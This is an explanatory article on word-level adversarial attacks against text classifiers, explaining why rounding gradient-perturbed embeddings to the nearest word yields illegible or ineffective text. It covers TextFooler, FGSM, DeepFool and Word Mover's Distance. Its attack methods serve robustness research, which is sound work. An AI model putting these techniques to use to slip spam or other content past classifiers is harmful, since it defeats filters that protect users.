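# Fluency loss in word-level adversarial text: why the nearest word does not guarantee a legible sentence

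## Word-level attacks and what makes a sentence legible

A word-level attack replaces words in a text so that a language model gives a wrong output. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test how reliable a model is, but a spammer could use one to get a message past a filter. The altered text is of little use unless people can still read it and understand it as they would the original. Many of the resulting texts don't meet this requirement because they contain grammatical errors or words that no one would choose.

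Word-level attacks usually target a text classifier, a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for a message, or "positive" or "negative" for a review. Minneker (2026), in *Text Classification*, writes the classifier as a function f: X → Y from the set of possible texts to the set of labels, trained on texts that are already labelled. Large language models can classify texts without that training. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, instructed two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, to sort messages, then mapped their written answers to labels. In either case, the model that an attack tries to mislead is called the victim model.

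### Why an image can change invisibly and a text cannot

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model misjudge it. The idea comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible" change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same change could mislead a second network trained on different pictures.

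Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why tiny changes to an image can change a network's answer. Digital images often use only 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. In one demonstration, shifting a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that 8 bits can record changed the network's answer. The effects of these shifts add up across the many pixels. If each of n input values moves by ε in the harmful direction, and the model's weights have an average size of m, the output of a simple linear model moves by εmn. The change in output therefore grows with the number of input values, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

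*Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input, x′ = x + δ, whose distance from the original stays below a limit, D(x, x′) < ε, and which changes the model's output, F(x′) ≠ F(x). The paper then lists the difficulties of applying this definition to text. Words are discrete, so "good" cannot be moved slightly toward "bad" in the way a pixel's value can be slightly changed. Readers notice a changed word, and a spelling or grammar checker placed in front of the model may also detect it. Changing one word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when an edit deletes "not", whereas changing a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal.

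*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) starts from the point that two different texts are never indistinguishable. One of its examples is a film review that advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" changed a classifier's verdict from negative to positive, although anyone who compares the two versions can see the extra letter. A "small" change to a text therefore has to mean something other than an invisible one, and researchers have not agreed on what.

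### Words as vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the idea with word counts from Wikipedia. "Computer" appears near "digital" 1,670 times, and "data" appears near it 1,683 times. For "information" the counts are 3,325 and 3,982, and for "cherry" they are 2 and 8. Each pair of counts is a small vector. Modern embeddings use learned numbers instead of raw counts, but they also rely on the observation that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings.

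There are two common ways to measure how close two vectors u and v are. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

Cosine similarity compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ, and |u| is the length of u.

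Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give different nearest words. On the counts above, the Euclidean distance from "digital" is about 2,833 to "information" but only about 2,364 to "cherry". Cosine similarity gives the more sensible answer, with 0.996 for "information" and 0.86 for "cherry". The Euclidean distance to "information" is large because that word has far larger counts than "digital", so its vector is much longer, though it points in nearly the same direction. If every vector is first rescaled to length 1, both measures rank the neighbours identically. "The nearest word" therefore depends on both the embeddings and the measure.

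The remaining tool is the gradient. During training, a quantity called the loss, L, measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input:

∇L = (∂L/∂x₁, …, ∂L/∂xₙ)

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute it and change the input to raise the loss. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the sign of each rate and moves every input value by the same small amount, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Changing an image this way produces another image, but changing a word embedding usually produces a vector that does not correspond to any word.

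### Two routes to a changed text

An attack can avoid this difficulty by using only words from the vocabulary. For each word it wants to replace, it tries substitutes from a candidate set. The best-known example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. TextFooler ranks the words in a text by how much the victim model's output changes when each is deleted. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 candidates whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.7. It measures this similarity with counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, then uses a separate sentence-encoding model to discard any that make the whole sentence too different from the original. It tests the remaining candidates on the victim model and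 stops if one changes the label. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the original label and moves to the next word.

Other attacks of this kind find their replacement words differently. BAE takes candidates from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. HotFlip uses the gradient only to estimate which swap of one real word for another would raise the loss most. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, still describes TextFooler and BAE as the standard baselines for word substitution.

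The other approach uses the image method almost unchanged. The attack adds a perturbation to the embeddings, usually along the gradient, and then replaces the shifted vectors with words. The simplest way is to choose the word nearest to each vector, which is known as rounding. Three of the six attacks compared in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) work this way. This approach is appealing because a single gradient calculation covers every position in the text. However, the word the attack submits may affect the victim model differently from the vector it tuned.

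The two routes overlap somewhat. In the same comparison, another attack rounds shifted vectors to words but then swaps those words in one at a time, checking the classifier after each swap. Nearness also matters on the first route, since TextFooler's candidates are near neighbours. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives a recent example, GAversary, which is a genetic algorithm (a search that recombines and mutates a population of trial solutions). GAversary hides a word, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and considers the words closest to that vector by Euclidean distance. It does not check the part of speech. In its best case it cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, but it changed nearly twice as many words and kept slightly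 less of the original's meaning by an automatic measure.

Studies usually summarize such results as an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version that misleads the victim model. Some papers instead report the accuracy that remains after the attack. Given the original accuracy, either figure can be calculated from the other. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model from 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5%, so it succeeded on 74.5 of every 86 texts that BERT had classified correctly, or 86.6%.

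An attack's success rate depends heavily on which altered texts it may use. Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a goal (the wrong output) plus a set of constraints, each a yes-or-no test on the original and altered text. Loosening a test can raise the success rate without any improvement in the search. The success rate also depends on the victim model, and the TextFooler figures are for models from 2019. Sultana and colleagues found that unguided edits such as typos, synonym swaps and blind paraphrase hardly ever misled GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, which newer models have since overtaken.

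### Four properties of a changed sentence

When people call an altered text "good" or "bad", they may be judging any of four properties. Suppose a hotel guest writes, "The lift was clean and the receptionist was friendly." Each altered version below loses one property and keeps the other three.

| Property lost | Altered sentence | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | The lift were clean and the receptionist was friendly. | The verb does not agree with its subject, though a hurried guest might well make the slip. |
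| Naturalness | The lift was unsoiled and the receptionist was amicable. | The grammar is sound, but hardly anyone writes a hotel review this way. |
| Preserved meaning | The lobby was clean and the receptionist was friendly. | The review is still positive, but it praises a different part of the hotel. |
| Preserved label | The elevator was clean and the receptionist was friendly. | For a classifier that sorts British from American English, the correct answer has changed. |

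The last row applies only to an unusual classifier, one whose labels depend on form. In sentiment analysis, the sorting of texts into positive and negative, a text that keeps its meaning nearly always keeps its label. Morris and colleagues give a similar case to the one in the row, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense but can move a passage from Modern to Early Modern English. It is easy to change the meaning and keep the label, as the lobby example shows. An attack can also change both. Xu and colleagues point out that attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial if the attack did not have to preserve the label. One could replace "amazing" with "awful", and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

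Researchers set different requirements for adversarial text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) calls a text valid if people still give it the original label, and natural if people take it for human writing. Jin and colleagues require that the label and meaning stay the same and that the text have "language fluency", meaning that it looks natural and grammatical. Fluency is commonly used in this wide sense, which is convenient, but a low fluency score does not show whether the fault is a wrong verb form or a word like "unsoiled".

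Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint, which provide a more exact vocabulary. They illustrate them with the opening line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, which compares someone to a summer's day:

- **Semantics**: the altered text must keep the original's meaning. "Winter's day" breaks this constraint.
- **Grammaticality**: the change must not introduce errors. "Shall I compares thee" does.
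- **Overlap**: the two texts must stay similar as strings of characters. A usual measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Heavy misspelling violates a strict limit.
- **Non-suspicion**: the text must appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical enough and keeps the sense, but no reader would believe that Shakespeare wrote it.

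Three of these match rows of the table. Overlap does not, because it concerns spelling rather than how a sentence reads. "Film" and "films" differ by one character, while "lift" and "elevator" differ by most of theirs. The label has no constraint of its own. Morris and colleagues treat preserving the meaning as the usual way to preserve the label, with exceptions like "wherefore".

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone who wants a plagiarised essay to pass a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but people who trade illegal copies of a document may know that someone has altered it and not mind as long as the content survives. The type of document also matters, since a sentence that looks innocent in a small child's homework may look suspicious in an academic paper.

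*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for running such attacks, groups its automatic checks under similar headings. It puts a limit on the distance between the old and new words' embeddings under semantics, where it is meant to protect meaning, and a separate check for matching parts of speech under grammaticality.

A word's nearest neighbours in an embedding may not fit the sentence it came from. Among the nearest neighbours of "sweet" in one set of embeddings, Jurafsky and Martin show "honey", "candy" and "juice", which all relate to sweetness, but "a very candy melon" is not English. In a French example from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), an attack limited to near neighbours changed "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") by replacing "pourquoi" with "interrogez", a form of the verb "to interrogate". *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment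 Classification* (2021) describes the output as "word-salad" when an attack replaces every token with a neighbour. The distance between two word vectors doesn't measure how the whole sentence reads. It is therefore unclear whether choosing the nearest word secures any of the four criteria: semantics, grammaticality, overlap or non-suspicion.

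## Turning perturbed vectors back into words

The rule for rounding a perturbed vector to a word is short, and its omissions cause many of the faults in the resulting sentences.

### Choosing words by direction

An early attack used the gradient without rounding. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier. It was a recurrent neural network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries forward information from earlier words. Its dictionary held 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers.

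The algorithm picks a word in the review and computes how the score of the current label changes with each of the word's 128 numbers. It keeps only the signs of these slopes. It then searches the whole dictionary for the word w that satisfies

w = argmin ‖sign(eᵢ − e(w)) − sign(Jᵢ)‖

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the word under attack, e(w) is the embedding of a candidate, and Jᵢ is the list of slopes. "Argmin" means "the w that makes the following quantity smallest". A candidate is a good match if most of its 128 numbers differ from the original word's in the direction that lowers the score. The algorithm makes the swap, then repeats this on other words until the label changes.

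This worked on all 2,000 reviews in the training set, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The test was easy in that the model had learned from those same reviews; on new reviews, it was right only 78.21% of the time even without an attack. The only output shown in the paper begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", where "Excellent" has replaced "I".

The formula explains that sentence quite well, because it compares directions and ignores distance. The new word can therefore lie anywhere in the embedding space and may have nothing in common with the old one. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) likewise attributes possible errors of syntax and meaning to the unrestricted search. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

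### The rounding procedure

Rounding takes distance into account. The whole attack has five steps:

1. The attack looks up the embedding eᵢ of each word in the text.
2. It runs the victim model on these vectors, calculates the loss for the correct label, and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each eᵢ.
3. It uses the gradient to choose a perturbation dᵢ for each position and adds it, which gives eᵢ + dᵢ.
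4. It replaces each of these sums with a word from the vocabulary V: wᵢ′ = argmin over w in V of ‖eᵢ + dᵢ − e(w)‖.
5. It joins the chosen words into a text and runs the victim model on that text.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so step 4 finds the smallest Euclidean distance. The rounding error is the distance that remains between the perturbed vector and the chosen word's embedding.

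Step 4 chooses the nearest word for each position separately. The formula does not include the neighboring words, so the choice for the second word of a sentence would be the same whether the third word was "is" or "are". It does not include the victim model either. The gradient has already shaped the perturbation, but the nearest word is not guaranteed to move the model's output the way the perturbation did. A label that changed in step 3 can therefore change back in step 4, and this can be detected only in step 5. Success measured before rounding applies only to the perturbed vectors, which cannot be entered as text.

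The original word stays in the vocabulary, so if the perturbation is too short, the nearest word is still the original. The length needed to reach a different word depends on how far away the original word's neighbours are.

### Three ways to choose the perturbation

The attacks that researchers have combined with rounding mostly come from image recognition. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It changes every number in a word's embedding by the same amount ε, and these small changes can add up to a long move. An embedding of n numbers moves a distance of ε√n, so with 300 numbers per word, a common size, ε = 0.25 moves each word by about 4.3.

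The fast gradient value method (FGVM) multiplies the gradient itself, instead of its signs, by a chosen factor to get the perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) points out that this sets no limit on the change to any single pixel and can produce larger local differences in an image. In a text, the method moves the vectors furthest for the words to which the model is most sensitive, and may hardly move the others.

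DeepFool, the third method, looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a classifier that computes a score f(x) and assigns one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. If the score is linear, f(x) = a · x + b, the boundary between the labels is flat, and the shortest way to it is

r = −f(x) · a / ‖a‖²

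A neural network's decision boundary is curved. DeepFool treats it as flat near the current point, takes the step, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes. Because it can stop exactly on the boundary, it then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across.

On images, DeepFool's perturbations were often about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and on one large dataset they were even smaller. Smaller changes to an image are harder for a viewer to notice. In text, however, they are a handicap once vectors are rounded to the nearest word, because a vector that barely moves rounds back to its original word. To have any effect on the text, an attacker has to push the vector far beyond the decision boundary, which removes much of the reason to search for the shortest perturbation.

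### A worked example

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and that "film" lies at (0, 0), "films" at (1, 0) and "movie" at (0, 2). The attack perturbs the vector for "film" in "The film is slow". The table gives the distance from the perturbed vector to each word.

| Perturbation | Distance to "film" | Distance to "films" | Distance to "movie" | Text after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
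| (0.4, 0.1) | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.94 | The film is slow |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.62 | The films is slow |

The perturbation (0.4, 0.1) leaves the word unchanged. The longer one, (0.6, 0.5), changes the word, but the new subject no longer agrees with its verb. "Movie" would have fitted the sentence, but it is 1.62 away and so is not the nearest word.

A victim model can be added to the example. Let its score depend only on the position (x₁, x₂) of this one word:

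f = 0.61 − 0.6x₁ − 0.5x₂

A positive score means the original label. "Film" scores 0.61, and the DeepFool formula gives (0.6, 0.5) as the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. With the extra 2%, the perturbation becomes (0.612, 0.51), the score falls to about −0.01, and the label changes. Rounding then moves the vector to "films", which scores +0.01 and restores the original label. The attack therefore fails, and the substitution leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

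"Movie" scores −0.39. It would have misled the model and left a normal English sentence. An attack that tried real words one at a time would have found it immediately. These coordinates are invented, and other numbers would give other outcomes, but they show that rounding can miss a word that is both more effective at misleading the model and more natural in the sentence.

### Rounding on film reviews and news

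Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran the fullest early test of the procedure in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*. They used IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and two collections of Reuters news reports, Reuters-2 with two topics and Reuters-5 with five. The victim model was a convolutional neural network, which detects informative short runs of words. They applied all three of the perturbation methods above and rounded the resulting vectors to the nearest entries in GloVe, a ready-made set of embeddings with a vocabulary of about 2.2 million.

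The 2.2-million-entry vocabulary is some 220 times the size of the dictionary that Papernot and colleagues searched. An exhaustive search for a 200-word review would have to compare about 440 million distances. A larger vocabulary is more likely to have an entry close to any given vector, so the rounding error shrinks. But English does not have 2.2 million words in ordinary use, so a list of that length also contains names, codes, misspellings and other strings that most readers have never seen, and rounding treats them exactly like common words.

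Gong and colleagues measured accuracy both before and after rounding, so their results separate an attack on vectors from an attack on text. These are two of the results for FGSM:

| Texts | ε | Accuracy on perturbed vectors | Accuracy on rounded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters-2 | 0.25 | 1.46% | 96.80% |
| IMDB | 0.40 | 12.13% | 13.34% |

The model classified 98.54% of unaltered Reuters-2 texts correctly. Perturbing the vectors lowered its accuracy by 97 percentage points to 1.46%, far worse than guessing between two labels. After the vectors were rounded back to words, accuracy was less than two percentage points below its original level.

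On IMDB, rounding recovered only 1.2 points of accuracy, so the attack on the text was almost as strong as the attack on the vectors. The larger ε may explain the difference, since it makes a vector more likely to land near a new word, but the two rows also differ in the kind of text and the task, so they don't isolate the cause. Either way, accuracy on perturbed vectors is a poor guide to accuracy on text, since the two can be nearly equal in one case and very different in another.

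Neither column measures whether anyone could read the result. To judge that, one has to read the altered texts that Gong and colleagues printed. In one review, "cliché" became "TahitiNut", which looks like a user name. Readers would almost certainly notice the change and be unable to work out what the reviewer had meant. The string still satisfied the replacement rule, which requires only that a word be in the vocabulary and have the vector nearest to the perturbed one.

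In one news report, "Planters Bank" became "Compost Bank". The grammar and capitalization are intact, and a reader who did not know the original might accept it as an odd name for a bank. But the report is now about a different institution, so its meaning has changed, although it probably keeps the same topic and therefore the same correct label. The swap also suggests that the embedding for "Planters" reflects gardening more than banking, which is one of several linguistic reasons why a near neighbour can be a bad substitute.

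The most troublesome example is a review in which rounding changed "4/10" to "7/10". The result is fluent, and no grammar checker or suspicious reader would object to it. But it turns a poor rating into a fairly good one, which changes the sentiment the classifier was supposed to judge. If the classifier moves towards "positive", it is responding sensibly to the changed text. The rest of the review may still be negative, in which case a person would find the text contradictory, but the rating is an important part of the review.

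Gong and colleagues judged their adversarial texts much more favourably. They called them "very high-quality", mainly because the texts differed from the originals by only a few words and, in many cases, changing a single word was enough to alter the text's label. They also reported that a numerical measure, Word Mover's Distance, was closely related to the quality of the texts.

The number of changes does matter, because a long review with one strange word is far easier to read than one in which every third word is strange, and people are used to typing errors. But the count only measures how much of the text the attack left alone. It doesn't measure whether the changed word fits, and all three examples above would pass as small edits. When a single word decides the label, that word is also rather likely to carry the opinion, such as a rating.

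### What Word Mover's Distance measures

Word Mover's Distance treats a text as a collection of points in the embedding space. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) defined it in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* as the least total distance that the words of one text must travel to match the words of another. They designed it to compare whole documents, for example to sort news articles by subject.

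The calculation starts by removing stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "in". Each remaining word receives a weight equal to its share of the text, so that four different words weigh 0.25 each. Moving weight from word i to word j costs the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, c(i, j). If Tᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that moves from i to j, then

WMD = min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ · c(i, j)

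All of the weight must move from the words of the old text to those of the new text, and each word of the new text must receive exactly its share.

Kusner and colleagues compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with two other sentences. Its Word Mover's Distance is 1.07 to "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and 1.63 to "The band gave a concert in Japan". Once stop words are removed, neither sentence shares a word with the original, so counting shared words would not distinguish them. Word Mover's Distance does, because "Illinois" is closer to "Chicago" than "Japan" is. The measure reflects how many content words changed and how far each one moved.

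The distance does not account for grammar. In the two-dimensional example, removing the stop words from "The film is slow" leaves "film" and "slow", with a weight of 0.5 each. Changing "film" to "films" gives a distance of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and changing it to "movie" gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. By this measure, the ungrammatical "The films is slow" is twice as close to the original as "The movie is slow", so choosing the closer text would mean choosing the ungrammatical one. "The film are slow" has a distance of zero, because "is" and "are" are both stop words.

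Word mover's distance also ignores word order. Yamagiwa, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix*, compared the sentence about Obama speaking to the media with two others, the paraphrase in which the President greets the press and a sentence in which the press greets the President. The distances were almost equal, 12.54 and 12.55, although the second sentence reverses the roles. The scale differs from that of Kusner and colleagues because the embeddings come from another model, BERT. Taking the embeddings from BERT's last layer, where each word's vector reflects its context, hardly helped, giving distances of 9.17 and 9.26. Adding information about how the words in each sentence relate to one another separated the two more clearly, with distances of 7.26 and 8.03. A rounding attack leaves the words in their places, so it won't swap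 the President and the press, but word order still matters because whether "films" is correct depends on the verb that comes after it.

The distance is even smaller in longer texts. If a text has 100 different content words and the attack replaces one of them, the distance is one hundredth of the gap between the old word and the new one, so even an absurd replacement adds little to the distance. In their experiments, Kusner and colleagues also excluded words without an embedding from the calculation. If someone applied that rule with a smaller vocabulary than the attack had used, a string like "TahitiNut" could add nothing to the distance.

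There is also a circularity in judging rounded text by this measure. The original word lies at distance ‖dᵢ‖ from the perturbed vector, so the nearest word cannot lie further from it than that. It follows that the replacement is never more than 2‖dᵢ‖ from the original word. If the measure uses the same embeddings as the attack and counts every word equally, then

WMD ≤ 2 × (average length of the perturbations)

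Keeping the perturbations short guarantees a low distance, regardless of how the sentences read. A low distance therefore partly confirms that the attack ran as configured.

Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, give another reason for caution. They compared the measure with a plain bag-of-words distance, which records how often each word occurs and ignores meaning. When both were normalized the same way, the bag-of-words distance classified documents about as well, and in embeddings with many dimensions even the distance values were similar. If this holds for adversarial texts, Word Mover's Distance does little more than count the changed words. It may not hold fully, because Sato and colleagues studied pairs of whole documents, whereas rounding deliberately picks neighbouring words, which are presumably closer together than usual.

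The relation that Gong and colleagues found between distance and quality is plausible, because texts with many distant replacements will have large distances and will usually read badly. But the measure cannot distinguish a good replacement from a bad one when both are near, and the fluency of a lightly edited sentence depends on that choice.

### Other tests of rounding

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, tried a variant that used cosine distance and a stronger victim model, BERT. They trained one perturbation and added it to every token's embedding in every text. At the largest size they tried, it reduced accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9% to 58.5%, while a random perturbation of the same size had no harmful effect. These figures are for perturbed vectors. To make texts, they found the nearest neighbour of each perturbed token,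 then replaced the one token per sentence whose neighbour was furthest away with that neighbour.

Gao and Oates's printed examples come from a task in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. When "The bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", BERT changed its verdict from acceptable to unacceptable. The new verdict was correct, because the replacement had made the sentence ungrammatical. With stop words removed, the Word Mover's Distance between the two sentences is zero. Gao and Oates acknowledge that the altered sentences are unlikely to be acceptable, which makes a low score on this task less surprising. In another example, the attack turned the full stop after "terry delighted" into a semicolon, and BERT wrongly changed its verdict from unacceptable to acceptable.

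Xu and colleagues compared the approach with attacks that swap one real word for another. They retested a fast gradient attack called FGM, along with FGVM and DeepFool, on several classifiers that predate today's large language models. One measure was BLEU, which scores the runs of words that two texts share and reaches 100 when they are identical. On short restaurant reviews, FGM lowered one classifier's accuracy only from 96.8% to 93.0%, yet the altered texts had a BLEU score of just 34.6. HotFlip, a word-swapping attack, lowered accuracy slightly more, to 92.5%, with a BLEU score of 92.6.

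The gap widened when the attacks had to lower accuracy further. When FGM reduced accuracy to about 73%, its BLEU score fell to 2.7, which means that almost none of the original wording survived. TextFooler reduced accuracy to a similar level with a score of 88.5. BLEU measures overlap, not fluency, but FGM also did worse on an automatic acceptability score, scoring −34.5 against TextFooler's −2.9 (less negative is better). At least for short reviews, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea of high-quality adversarial texts that differ from the originals by a few words. Xu and colleagues concluded that "directly mapping from perturbed word embedding is not applicable in NLP" (natural language processing).

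## How rounding cancels small changes and enlarges others

Rounding changes the perturbation that the attack calculated before it reaches the victim model. If the perturbation is too short to change the word, the resulting shift is zero. Otherwise, the shift is the full step to a new word, which can be longer than the perturbation and point in a different direction.

### The half-distance condition

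Let e(w) be the embedding of the original word, e(w′) the embedding of another word, and g = e(w′) − e(w) the gap between them. The perturbed vector e(w) + d lies at distance ‖d‖ from the original word and ‖d − g‖ from the other one. It is closer to w′ if

‖d − g‖² < ‖d‖²

The left side multiplies out to ‖d‖² − 2 d · g + ‖g‖², so the condition becomes

d · g > ½‖g‖²

Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove the same result for a privacy method that adds random noise to word embeddings and then rounds them. If we divide both sides of the inequality by ‖g‖, the left side becomes the distance that d covers in the direction of w′, and the right side becomes half the gap. The perturbation therefore has to carry the vector more than halfway to the new word. Movement at right angles to the gap doesn't count, however large it is.

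The shortest perturbation d that changes a word to w′ points straight at w′ and is just over half as long as the distance between them. If d is shorter than half the distance to the word's nearest neighbour, it rounds back to the original word. Every word therefore has a region around it in which all vectors round to that word. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a Voronoi region, the standard term in geometry. Its boundaries lie halfway between the word and its neighbours.

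Meeting the condition is not enough for w′ to be chosen, because a third word may be closer still. The squared distance from the perturbed vector to any word equals ‖d‖² − 2(d · g − ½‖g‖²), and ‖d‖² is the same for all of them. Rounding therefore picks the word with the highest value of

s(w′) = d · g − ½‖g‖²

For the original word, s is 0. The first term favours words in the direction of the perturbation, and the second penalises words far from the original.

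### What happens to the loss

In the film example, the perturbation was (0.6, 0.5). For "films", s is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and for "movie" it is 1 − 2 = −1, so rounding selects "films". The realized shift is (1, 0). Rounding has increased the movement in the first number from 0.6 to 1 and reduced the movement in the second from 0.5 to 0. The realized shift minus the perturbation is (0.4, −0.5), whose length, 0.64, is the rounding error.

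For a small shift d, the loss changes by approximately the gradient multiplied by the shift, ∇L · d. Suppose a different victim model from the one used earlier has a gradient of (0.3, 1) at "film". The perturbation should raise the loss by 0.3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.68, but the rounded word raises it by only 0.3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.30. Rounding removes more than half of the gain, although the realized shift is longer than the planned one (1 against 0.78), because the loss depends mainly on the second number in the shift and no word was close enough in that direction.

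A perturbation with a higher predicted gain can produce a lower actual gain after rounding. If the attack keeps the length of 0.78 but points exactly along the gradient, the perturbation is (0.22, 0.75), with a predicted gain of 0.82. The result rounds back to "film", so the actual gain is zero. Lengthening the perturbation by about a third makes the result round to "movie", which has a predicted gain of 2.0. As the perturbation grows, the gain on the vectors rises smoothly, while the gain on the text stays at zero until the nearest word changes, then jumps.

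Attacks such as FGVM follow the gradient exactly, so d = t∇L for some positive t, and any word that meets the half-distance condition also has ∇L · g > 0. To a first approximation, a changed word then always raises the loss, by up to twice the planned amount. FGSM has no such guarantee because it keeps only the signs of the gradient. Even for FGVM, the approximation assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the new word. That is reasonable for a tiny step, but the steps produced by rounding are larger.

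### Why attackers enlarge the perturbation

The tiny changes that add up across an image can't do so in a text, because rounding cancels each one separately before it reaches the model. This fits the Reuters-2 result, where rounding raised accuracy from 1.46% back to 96.80%.

The obvious remedy is a larger perturbation. Multiplying d by a factor t changes the rule to

s(w′) = t(d · g) − ½‖g‖²

As t grows, more positions have at least one word with a value above 0, so more words change. The penalty for distance stays fixed, so it matters less in comparison, and rounding can choose a more distant word than it did before. In the film example, rounding chooses "films" until the perturbation reaches 3.75 times its original size, and "movie" after that.

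The switch to "movie" improves the sentence only because the example vocabulary has just three words. In a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands, a distant word is more likely to be unrelated to the original. With a very large t, the choice depends almost entirely on direction, much as it did in the dictionary search of Papernot and colleagues. The chosen word is still the nearest one to the perturbed vector, but it isn't near the original word.

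An attacker who wants fluent text would prefer to make many slight changes, but rounding prevents this because no word can be changed by less than the distance to its nearest neighbour.

### No single size fits a vocabulary

Those distances differ from word to word. Asghar and colleagues explain the effect with a map of the United States. A resident of Hawaii who moves a moderate distance in a random direction lands in the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. The same move from Kansas may well end in another state. A word with distant neighbours is like Hawaii, so a moderate change tends to round back to the same word.

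FGSM moves every embedding the same distance, so it changes words in crowded areas and leaves isolated words unchanged. Whether a word changes therefore depends partly on how close its neighbours are, which is unrelated to how much the word matters to the victim model. FGVM varies the distance with the model's sensitivity, but not with the spacing between words. With either method, an ε large enough to change an isolated word can push a word in a crowded area far past its closest neighbours.

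Privacy researchers have faced the same problem. Earlier methods applied the same level of noise to every word. *A Neighbourhood-Aware Differential Privacy Mechanism for Static Word Embeddings* (2023) instead computes each word's average distance to its nearest neighbours and sorts the vocabulary into a dense and a sparse group of roughly equal size.

In *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019) measured the distance from each of 319,000 words to its neighbours in two ready-made sets of embeddings, GloVe and fastText. The distances followed different patterns in the two sets, with a wider spread in fastText, so an ε tuned on one set can't simply be reused on the other.

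A larger vocabulary also makes words easier to change, because a new word can shrink the regions of existing words but never enlarge them. *CANDI* (2025), a paper on generating text from noise, confirms this with the embeddings of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Small amounts of noise disturbed the identity of tokens less when the experimenters kept only a random subset of the vocabulary.

### The original word or a distant one

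Adding noise to a word embedding and rounding to the nearest word rarely produces a moderately similar word. Asghar and colleagues sampled 5,000 words, added noise of various sizes and rounded the results. The output was nearly always either the original word or one outside its 100 nearest neighbours. With whole numbers, by contrast, adding a little random noise to 400,000 and rounding gives 400,000 or a number close to it.

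They trace this to the spacing of words in high-dimensional space. A word's nearest neighbour is far away, but the second, third and hundredth are not much further. A perturbation long enough to leave the original word's region can therefore land on many other words, and the closest has only a slight advantage over the rest.

Random noise also spreads across all the dimensions. In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√n. With 100 dimensions, noise of length 10 moves the vector only about 1 unit toward any particular neighbour.

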